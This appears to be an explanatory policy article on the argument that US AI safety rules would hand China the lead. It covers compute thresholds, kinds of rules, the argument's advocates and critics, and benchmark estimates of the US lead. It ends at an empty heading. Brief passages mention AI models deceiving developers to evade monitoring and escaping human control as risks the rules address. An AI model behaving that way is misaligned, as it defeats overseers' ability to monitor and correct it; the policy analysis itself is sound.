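# The argument that AI safety rules would hand China the lead

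## What is being regulated, and what does "the AI race" mean?

The China argument is the claim that the United States should not impose safety rules on its most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models because doing so would hand China the lead. Officials of the second Trump administration and some technology investors have made this argument since 2025, mostly against bills in Congress and state laws. Their opponents include researchers, lawmakers and some people at AI companies, who fear that the most capable systems could cause mass death or escape human control. In this debate, the lead is the number of months by which the best American models precede Chinese models of equal capability, and the China argument assumes that safety rules would shorten it.

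### Frontier models and the 10^26 line

The rules apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. One such model can write software, answer medical questions and summarise contracts, while older systems did a single job. People disagree about where the frontier starts. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) distinguishes three approaches. The first is to compare a model with the best existing models, as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit did. The second is to also consider whether the model could have capabilities that endanger public safety. The third, which governments tend to use in binding rules, is to measure the computation used to train the model.

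A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them gradually as a computer passes data through the model. Compute is the chips and processing capacity that do this work, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations the training takes. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) would occupy about 10,000 of these chips for a year. The California Legislature set its threshold at 10^26 in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and President Biden used the same figure in his executive order of October 2023, which President Trump has since revoked. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25.

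Heim and Koessler defend counting training operations as a practical way to identify potentially dangerous models. Researchers have found that a model's errors fall predictably as training compute grows, and lower error tends to bring wider capabilities, including some, such as hacking, that help attackers as well as defenders. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, and the company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the model. Because compute costs money, the threshold also spares small firms. Tests of what a model can do would track danger more closely, but they can't be run before the model exists. Heim and Koessler therefore want the threshold to serve only as a first filter that picks out the models that deserve scrutiny, with tests used to decide what the developer must do about them.

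Critics doubt that the filter will keep working. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Algorithms improve, so reaching the same capability takes less compute every year. Developers can also let a finished model work longer on each question, which improves its answers without any more training. Or they can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation, and get comparable abilities far more cheaply. Distillation also matters to the China argument because it lets a company that is behind learn from one that is ahead. It is a form of drafting, a cycling term used here for all the ways a follower gains from trailing a leader.

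Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the compute used in the main training run, because in 2024 refining a model afterwards usually added about 1% to the total. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that by 2026 reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers, had grown in relative importance, as had the compute a model uses when it runs. California counts reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, which now looks like the better choice, but it leaves out the compute used to run the model. A fixed threshold also covers more models as budgets grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. California reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, partly to exempt small firms.

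Because frontier training needs so many chips, the US also uses compute to put pressure on China, through export controls that limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* describes the goal of these controls as limiting Chinese access to, and development of, technologies that threaten US national security. Congress set up the commission in 2000 to study the security side of trade with China.

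AI models also differ in how their developers release them. Many American developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while developers of open-weight models publish the weights so that anyone can run or modify the model. A company can switch off a model it hosts, but it cannot recall weights that others have already copied, so a rule that relies on withdrawing a dangerous model would not remove those copies.

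### The dangers and the rules

Safety rules for frontier models aim at catastrophic risks, meaning risks of mass death or comparable harm. California's statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The law names three routes to such an incident: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision; and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. An existential risk is a catastrophic risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control of its future. Of the three routes, the last is the most plainly connected to existential risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple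 Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the fear as losing the future to agents far more intelligent than humans. It is unclear whether the rules on offer could prevent that, since most of them came out of debates about weapons, hacking and accidents on a smaller scale.

The proposals vary widely in how much they require of developers, and some do not affect when a model is released. Under the lightest requirement, a developer publishes a plan on its website explaining how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it will do if so, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. No official has to approve the plan, although in California the company must follow it. The state's legislature found that the major developers already published such plans voluntarily, but that their reporting was uneven.

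Incident reporting rules apply after something has gone wrong. A Californian developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, outside tests designed to provoke that behaviour.

In an independent audit, an outsider checks whether the company does what its plan promises. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have had licensed auditors examine the largest developers every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Audits take staff time and money, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that small startups unable to manage even a basic one might forgo launching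 products. But an audit on a fixed schedule can run alongside development without delaying any particular model.

Pre-release testing, in which a government body or an outside laboratory examines a model before the public gets it, does affect the release schedule. The current federal scheme, which President Trump created by executive order in June 2026, is voluntary, and a developer that dislikes the results may still release its model. The scheme contemplates a 30-day window. The law firm Slaughter and May reports in *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) that officials cut the window from 90 days to meet industry concerns.

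Under pre-release approval, a developer may not release a model until a public body has cleared it, much as a drug company waits for a medicines regulator. How much this holds developers back depends on how long the regulator takes and how often it refuses. Politicians on both sides blur the difference between testing and approval, and the June 2026 order does not require any kind of clearance. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House since July 2026, would give the government a narrower power to stop a model. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a cabinet secretary could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one.

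The strictest proposals limit AI development itself. A government might cap the compute used in any training run or forbid training beyond a certain capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if new methods let developers reach dangerous capabilities below the cap, governments may also need to restrict AI research, ideally only research that raises general capabilities. Such restrictions look more feasible while few people can advance the frontier, and much less feasible once AI systems do the research themselves. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up, can take the form of such legal limits, but companies can also slow down on their own or by agreement with each other.

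Another dispute is over who gets to write these rules. Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing new duties of the same kind on AI developers. In November 2026 Trahan, one of its two sponsors, published a revision that would let stricter state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports this arrangement under the name "floor preemption".

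### Three contests under one name

How much a month of delay matters depends on which race people mean. Some mean the race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The usual milestone on the way is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Rendall and colleagues describe as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The argument for haste rests on a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do AI research help build better systems, which do the research faster still. A country a few months ahead at the start of the loop might soon be far ahead. Some writers conclude that the first to reach superintelligence could dominate the world, while others reply that spies would soon steal any such advantage. If the feedback loop is real, a month matters a great deal, but the loop also gives humans less time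 to notice that they are losing control. The people who take this version of the race most seriously therefore also have the most reason to worry about safety.

A second contest is to supply the largest share of the models, chips and cloud services that other countries buy and build on. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which reported to Congress and the president in 2021, linked market share to national power. In *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of its final report, the commission reasoned that the country with the most resilient and productive economy would be best placed to lead the world. This contest has no end point. Buyers weigh price, reliability and openness as well as capability, and they can change supplier, so a late release loses some sales and perhaps some loyal customers. Compliance costs matter in this contest even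 when they don't delay a release.

Military advantage comes from putting AI into weapons, intelligence work and cyber defence, which depends on procurement and training as much as on having the best model. The NSCAI's chairman Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and his deputy Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, complained in their covering letter that the US government was a long way from being "AI-ready". They wrote that its slowness frustrated the commission's business leaders most, because they knew that large institutions could adopt AI. Rules for commercial developers need not bind the armed forces. California's definition of catastrophic risk, for instance, leaves out the lawful activity of the federal government. Such rules could still deprive the Pentagon of better models later by slowing commercial development, and a military version of the China argument has to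 show that they would.

### Race talk before 2025

China's government was the first to put its ambition in writing. In July 2017 the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a plan to build a "first-mover advantage" in AI, available in English as DigiChina's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). China was to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The council also wanted AI for national defence, and admitted that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. None of the three goals mentions AI that surpasses humans. The 2025 goal includes the first AI laws and a capacity to assess and control the technology's safety, so Beijing's best-known statement of ambition treated regulation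 as part of the programme.

The American answer came from the NSCAI. "We must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China," Schmidt and Work wrote in their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*. They judged China an equal in many areas and described the contest as one of values too, pointing to Beijing's use of AI for surveillance and repression. They proposed $40 billion for research and development, perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, more skilled immigration, and a White House council to run the strategy. The letter calls for democracies to build privacy protection into the technology and does not ask for lighter regulation.

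In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made AGI the goal of the race. Its first key recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which it defined as systems that match or exceed humans in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The government would offer multi-year contracts to AI, cloud and data-centre companies and give their supplies a top priority rating in defence procurement. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. Explaining the proposal to Axios (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken argued that it was critical for the United States to be "the first mover". The commission was still using the race to argue for public spending and contracts.

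The claim that America must win the AI race is separate from the claim that it must therefore not regulate AI. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) calls the second claim the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that dismantling safety oversight will bring security through dominance in AI. Abiri writes that this belief has spread among policymakers worldwide since 2022. Other scholars have disputed the arms-race comparison since at least 2019, but Abiri asks whether deregulation would bring the promised security even if the race is real.

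## Who argues that safety rules would hand China the lead, and what exactly do they claim?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen set out an early version of the China argument in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" over AI had reached Washington (Shin, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, 2023). Much of the essay answers people who feared the technology, but it ends with a danger Andreessen considered real and "probably the scariest", which was that the Chinese Communist Party was building AI too. His central claim was that "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). He believed the party wanted AI to control its population and would spread it abroad through 5G networks, Belt and Road loans and apps such as TikTok (reproduced in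 *Why AI Will Save the World*, buchman.co.il). He wanted the West to seek technological superiority and ignore "ungrounded panics".

### From dominance to deregulation

Trump made AI dominance official policy on 23 January 2025, three days into his second term, with Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order and to suspend or rescind whatever stood in the way of dominance. The order, which does not mention China, also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

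David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's "AI and crypto czar", drew the connection four days later. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released R1, which it presented as a match for the best American models at a much lower price. Sacks wrote on X that Trump had been right to drop Biden's order, which he said had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same. (Obviously not.)" Abiri records the post, which contains most of the China argument.

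A week later, Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), explained how regulation might produce a Chinese win. In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, Perault (2025) argued that if a few states pass conflicting laws on how developers build models, a startup with no lawyer has to pull engineers off its product to deal with compliance. American products would then improve more slowly, and users would turn to foreign ones, possibly from China or Russia. Perault pointed out that Texas and California did not set American policy in the space race. He wanted Congress to write any rules on the design and performance of models, and the states to keep enforcing their existing laws on consumer protection, civil rights and crime.

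Vice President JD Vance delivered the message at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*, called his speech a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", he said, according to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, and he added that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He also spoke of rivals in general terms. According to Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he accused "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI to censor speech and watch users, and some authoritarian regimes of stealing AI to strengthen their armed forces.

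OpenAI (2025), the maker of ChatGPT, was far more explicit in the proposals for the action plan that it sent the White House on 13 March. It described a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and listed China's strategic advantages. It said that China, as an authoritarian state, could quickly marshal data, energy and money, and could press countries that need infrastructure funds to adopt its AI. It also said that China would benefit from the laws of democracies. Copyright rules would bind American companies but probably not Chinese ones, and American states were passing AI laws that they could enforce more easily against domestic companies than against Chinese ones, which OpenAI called "regulatory arbitrage". It judged that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing", and asked for a voluntary partnership with Washington that would shield participating companies from state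 rules on frontier model security. Its example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024.

Fortune (2025) noted that day that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for AI regulation many times before. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, compared the biggest firms' published proposals and found that they wanted different things. Google, like OpenAI, asked Washington to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also wrote of preserving American dominance, but it wanted the government to be able to test any powerful system quickly.

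The argument's main advocate in Congress was Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. In the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". He opened the hearing, titled "Winning the AI Race", by predicting that the leading country in AI "will shape the 21st century global order", according to the transcript in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sen. Ted Cruz presiding over hearing with Sam Altman* (2025). Cruz then asked the four witnesses, including Sam Altman, what a heavy-handed European approach would do. He told Fox Business in *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* that all four thought it would be disastrous. But he had asked about the heaviest kind of regulation, and Altman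 also told the senators that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", as Abiri notes. The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, said that she too wanted to win against China, but the two parties disagreed about whether rules would lose the race.

The House voted that month to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, and the Senate removed the provision from the bill in July.

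Later in July the White House published its plan, "Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan". *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a summary by the law firm Skadden, describes it as a programme of deregulation, faster permits, government purchasing and export controls. Sacks had similarly told a conference in June that winning meant out-innovating competitors, building the most infrastructure and having the biggest ecosystem of users and partners, CIO Dive reported. By the administration's own account, the lead depends on much besides regulation.

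Trump explicitly linked state laws to the race on 11 December 2025 in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that to win, its companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He complained that fifty different state regimes make compliance hard, above all for startups. He also objected that some state laws force what he called ideological bias into models, citing Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, and that others reach beyond the state's borders. Only the first complaint has much to do with speed.

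The order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and the commerce secretary to publish a list of the most onerous ones. States on that list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and the states' own use of AI. He wanted the national framework to protect children, copyright and communities and to prevent censorship. He did not include catastrophic risk among these aims, and he again did not name China.

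### David Sacks in 2026

Sacks made the argument most often after that, and his target shifted during 2026. In January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he was still attacking the states. "If we have 1,200 different AI laws in the states" holding back innovation, he said, "I worry that we could lose the AI race". He called the pessimism behind such rules a "self-inflicted injury", according to Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*. OpenAI had counted 781 AI-related bills in March 2025, and that June Sacks had spoken of about 1,000 bills going through state legislatures. The 1,200 looks like a later count of the same kind, mostly of proposals rather than enacted laws, on subjects from hiring to chatbots. Few would affect the training or release of a frontier model.

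By June, opponents of AI rules were worried about federal regulation. Trump had just signed the order that created voluntary pre-release testing, and some people in Washington wanted to require approval. Sacks, who had given up his title as AI czar, compared that idea to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. In an interview reported by Fox Business in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, he warned that the country could lose the race "if you try to have an FDA for AI". He said, "We're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

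In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that beat leading American ones on some tests. Sacks used it as an example in a post against AI regulation, which Axios reported in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. He wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, and that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down". He recommended "permissionless innovation", which he credited with winning the internet for America, and dealing with risks "in a targeted way". Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block any frontier model that failed independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue. Axios read Sacks' post as an answer to that proposal.

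### The argument in five premises

Sacks comes closest to making the whole case, but no one statement contains all of it. Assembled from what its advocates have said, it runs like this:

1. The country that leads in AI gains large economic, military and political advantages.
2. The American lead over China is only a matter of months.
3. Safety rules would cost American developers a meaningful part of that lead.
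4. China will not bind its own developers in a comparable way.
5. A Chinese lead would be worse than the added risk of unregulated American development.

The conclusion is that the United States should not impose the rules, and it depends on all five premises. If leading brings little benefit, losing the lead matters little. If the lead is several years long, the United States can give up some of it to be more cautious. If the rules barely slow American AI development, they don't threaten the lead. If China accepts limits that slow it just as much, the gap stays the same.

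How much a safety rule would shrink the lead depends on how long it delays a model and whether the developer's other work stops. Sacks puts the lead at six to nine months. If a regulator held a model for 90 days and its developer could do nothing else in the meantime, the hold would use up between a third and a half of that lead. Under the same assumption, a 30-day hold, the window in Trump's voluntary scheme, would use up between a ninth and a sixth. But if engineers keep building the next model during the review, the hold delays sales and leaves most of the lead in capability intact. Such a delay would matter much less to someone worried about who reaches superintelligence first than to someone worried about market share.

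The argument's advocates have done least to compare a Chinese lead with the risk of unregulated development. Cruz and Andreessen describe how bad a Chinese victory would be, but to show that a rule is a mistake, they would also need to estimate how much it raises the chance of that victory and how much it lowers the chance of a catastrophe at home. Suppose a rule raised the chance of a Chinese lead by five percentage points and cut the chance of a catastrophe by one point. It would do more harm than good only if a catastrophe were less than five times as bad as a Chinese lead. Most people would consider human extinction well over five times as bad, so the rule's opponents would have to argue that it hardly reduces the risk at all.

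There is a serious case for this argument. American rules bind American developers. If a Chinese company reaches the same dangerous capability a few months later without comparable safeguards, the world faces the danger anyway, and the United States faces it while behind China. Kimi K3 fits this description, since Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, and Axios points out that American regulators have no direct control over such a release. Requiring approval would delay American models while companies and governments everywhere ran the Chinese one. But lifting American rules would not stop Moonshot. The Chinese model is a reason to doubt that approval at home is enough, but it is a reason against approval only if delaying American models makes people less safe.

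### A short lead and a lasting prize

Abiri, who teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, has published the most developed critique of this argument, and he reduces the argument to three assumptions. The "durable lead" assumption is that a burst of speed from removing rules creates a technological gap that rivals cannot soon close. The "low drag" assumption, despite its name, is that rules slow development enough that removing them would speed it up substantially. The "net security benefit" assumption is that reaching the frontier first adds more to a country's security than hasty, lightly governed deployment takes away. Abiri rejects all three. He argues that advantages in AI disappear within months, that well-designed rules can speed up development, and that racing gives adversaries dangerous tools sooner.

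His version differs from the five premises in that it has no separate premise about what China will do, and he treats the existence of Chinese rules as evidence about how much rules slow AI development. He also says his opponents promise an "unassailable lead" and believe a month of speed is worth more than any reduction in risk. Sacks claims less. He accepts targeted measures and speaks of a narrow lead that America must defend, so showing that leads are short doesn't refute him.

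Sacks put the US lead at three to six months in June 2025 and at six to nine months a year later. A lead this small makes it harder for him to explain why it matters so much. If leads of this size open and close from one model to the next, losing a month does little harm, because the next release may win it back. Every month counts only if a brief advantage at some point becomes permanent.

Abiri traces one account of how a lead in AI could become lasting to a 2018 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report argued that the first country to lead in AI would gain compounding advantages that others could not overcome. AI that speeds up AI research would compound a lead in this way. Abiri concedes that giving up safety oversight for a year of superiority might be rational if that year brought decisive strategic benefits. But the same feedback loop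 makes a loss of control more likely, so the added risk of giving up oversight grows along with the benefits.

The other account is about customers. Sacks said in 2025 that if Huawei, the Chinese technology company, had 80% of the world market in five years, "that means we lost". Andreessen's worry about 5G networks and Belt and Road loans is similar. Countries that build on Chinese systems may find it expensive to leave them. A temporary advantage could plausibly become a lasting one this way, even without superintelligence. But a month's delay to a release would have little effect on market share in five years. "Every month counts" therefore fits the compounding account much better, and Sacks switches between the two.

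### State laws, pre-release approval and any slowdown

Advocates use the same language about China against three different kinds of policy, and the evidence needed to support it differs each time.

Critics of state AI laws complain that there are too many of them and that they conflict. R Street's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness*, a July 2025 commentary from a free-market think tank, says that California, New York, Colorado and Illinois alone were considering more than 240 AI laws, and that state proposals in 2024 contained 57 different definitions of AI and automated decision systems. This supports a single national standard. People who make this argument generally want that standard to be light, as Trump's phrase "minimally burdensome" shows, but the number of state bills is no reason for a light one, because a strict federal safety law would solve both problems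 just as well. Perault's point about startups also has limited force against frontier safety laws, because a startup without a lawyer earns far less than the revenue at which California's heavier duties begin.

The China argument against pre-release approval is about delay. If a regulator takes three months to clear each model, a company cannot shorten that wait by hiring more staff, so the number of months in the American lead matters directly. This is the most precise use of the China argument and the easiest to test, but it doesn't apply to published safety plans, incident reports or audits that run while development continues, so a person could accept everything Sacks says about an FDA for AI and still support California's law.

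The broadest version of the argument opposes any slowdown, whether by law, by agreement or by a company's own choice. Andreessen's essay uses it this way, as did Trump when he refused to slow down after AI executives called for a slower pace in September 2026. This version needs little proof that a slowdown would delay AI development, because delay is the purpose. It depends almost entirely on whether China would use that time to overtake the United States, and whether the safety work done in the meantime would be worth the lost time.

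### Can someone who fears existential risk make the argument?

Someone can accept all five premises without thinking that AI is safe. The last one compares two dangers, so a person can believe that AI might end human civilisation and still prefer that an American company build it first. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took roughly this position before a Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He warned of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years, and argued that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries with different values. Abiri quotes both claims as an example of race thinking. OpenAI's submission also treats some dangers as real. It mentions cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and in it OpenAI offered to help the government evaluate frontier models.

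Others who make this argument reject the fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. Andreessen wrote that AI "doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive", and, according to Wladawsky-Berger, compared the idea with a toaster deciding to burn down the house. Sacks told his 2025 audience that a "doomer cult" had captured many people's minds. A year later he called AI "the new climate change", an imminent catastrophe that people invoke to justify government intervention on "very little evidence". But in the same interview he described Mythos, an Anthropic model, as "at the level of a cyber weapon" and said he was open to evidence of other problems.

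Vance and Trump belong in neither group. Vance changed the subject from safety to opportunity, and Trump's two orders contain no view on whether AI could escape human control. Cruz had raised the matter, according to Fox Business, when he asked Elon Musk about the risks of "killer robots" in an interview on "Verdict w/Ted Cruz".

Whether a speaker accepts the risk changes what they have to prove. For someone who thinks the danger is imaginary, safety rules bring no benefit, so any drawback is reason enough to oppose them, and the Chinese threat only makes the mistake worse. Sacks could drop the point about China and still object to an FDA for AI. For someone who shares Amodei's fears, the rules might prevent something terrible, and the case against them depends entirely on what China would do. Evidence that Chinese developers were far behind, or that Beijing would accept limits, ought to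 change the mind of someone in Amodei's position, but it would leave Andreessen's opposition largely unchanged.

### Who stands to gain

Many of the people making the argument would profit if it prevailed. Andreessen's firm, a16z, invests in technology companies, and Perault's article carries a notice that funds a16z manages may hold stakes in companies the firm writes about. OpenAI asked for protection from liability under state law in the same document in which it described the Chinese threat. Sacks made his career as a technology investor and described his government job as a "bridge" between Silicon Valley and Washington. In June 2025 he urged business technology leaders to get organised and speak out on behalf of industry.

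Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, are among the main backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. It supports candidates who favour a single, light federal framework for AI. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's frontier AI safety bill. The committee's leaders said the bill would slow American progress and help China win.

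Technology companies had cited competition from China to argue against other kinds of regulation well before this. Abiri cites Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony, prepared when some politicians wanted to break up Facebook. Zuckerberg planned to say that a break-up would strengthen Chinese companies. Abiri concludes that the argument persists because it serves companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. He draws on the work of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who has called the AI race a dangerous fiction. Ó hÉigeartaigh later studied technology firms' part in the race story in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), written with Lu, Snell and Hashim.

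Sacks makes the same accusation against supporters of regulation. In a statement to Axios, he blamed the push for "bureaucratic controls" partly on "companies seeking regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules they can afford to follow and their smaller rivals can't. Perault says a large platform may have hundreds of lawyers and can assign a few of them to compliance, while the same work can cripple a startup. The charge is somewhat plausible against Anthropic, which sells access to its models without releasing their weights and would face less competition if a regulator delayed an American open-weight rival. It fits OpenAI less well, because OpenAI is one of the largest firms in the field and asked for relief from state rules.

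Commercial motives on either side don't settle whether the premises are true, but they are a reason to ask for the evidence behind a convenient number. Neither CIO Dive nor Fox Business reports any basis for Sacks's estimate of the American lead in months.

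## How far ahead is the United States, and how long do leads last?

Several organisations have estimated the US lead over China, and their figures for 2026 mostly fall between four and eight months. Sacks's figure of six to nine months, from June 2026, is at the upper end. The estimates differ partly because the organisations use different tests and count the months differently.

### Turning a test score into months

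The basic way to measure the American lead is to give American and Chinese models the same tests, find the American model that the best Chinese one has just matched, and count the months since the American model's release. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. For every day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and calculates how long ago the leading American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, and then it falls. Up to December 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14, and no Chinese model led the index.

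The measured length of a lead depends heavily on the starting date. In April 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released GLM-5.1, which scored 149.94 in a later table by Epoch AI, practically the same as GPT-5's 150. OpenAI had released GPT-5 eight months earlier, so the gap measured from that release was eight months. But American scores barely rose after GPT-5 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so under Epoch's rule the gap on the day GLM-5.1 came out was less than five months.

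Epoch also compared open-weight models with closed ones, which roughly compares China with the United States because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed by four months on average, or by eight points on the index. Epoch also found that the frontier has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, gaining eight points takes about seven months, so Epoch's data can support a gap of either four or seven months.

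The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, compares AI models using a method from school exams, with models as the students and test tasks as the questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI (2026) estimated these abilities from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It scored DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026, at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, which means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, so CAISI estimated the lag at about eight months.

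### Why the tests disagree

DeepSeek's own results put the same model only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing any results and included some private ones that developers could not have trained on. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 74% and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI also rated Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, lower than its developer did. Z.ai claimed it was roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both only a few months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed it level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the private software test.

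The gap also varies by skill. When CAISI (2025) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, it solved 93% of one set of competition mathematics problems, slightly more than GPT-5, but only 40% of the hacking tasks in the Cybench benchmark, where GPT-5 solved 74%. Two months earlier, CAISI had found that the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented that result as proof that "American AI dominates".

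*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the gap in hacking ability only. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The study compared open models with closed ones, but both of the open models it tested were Chinese. AISI cautioned that its finding did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

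Some widely quoted estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models are percentages. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the top models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts found a gap of 6% in June 2026, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) gave about 3%. These percentages depend heavily on how hard the tests are. GLM-5.2 and the best American models all scored 95% or higher on the three mathematics benchmarks CAISI gave GLM-5.2, so no large percentage gap was possible on those tests, however different the models were at other work.

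The evaluation company Arena runs blind votes, in which people see the work of two models without knowing which models made it and choose the one they prefer. The results are a good guide to what customers like, but a voter can't easily tell from one web page whether a model could carry out a long task unsupervised.

### Kimi K3

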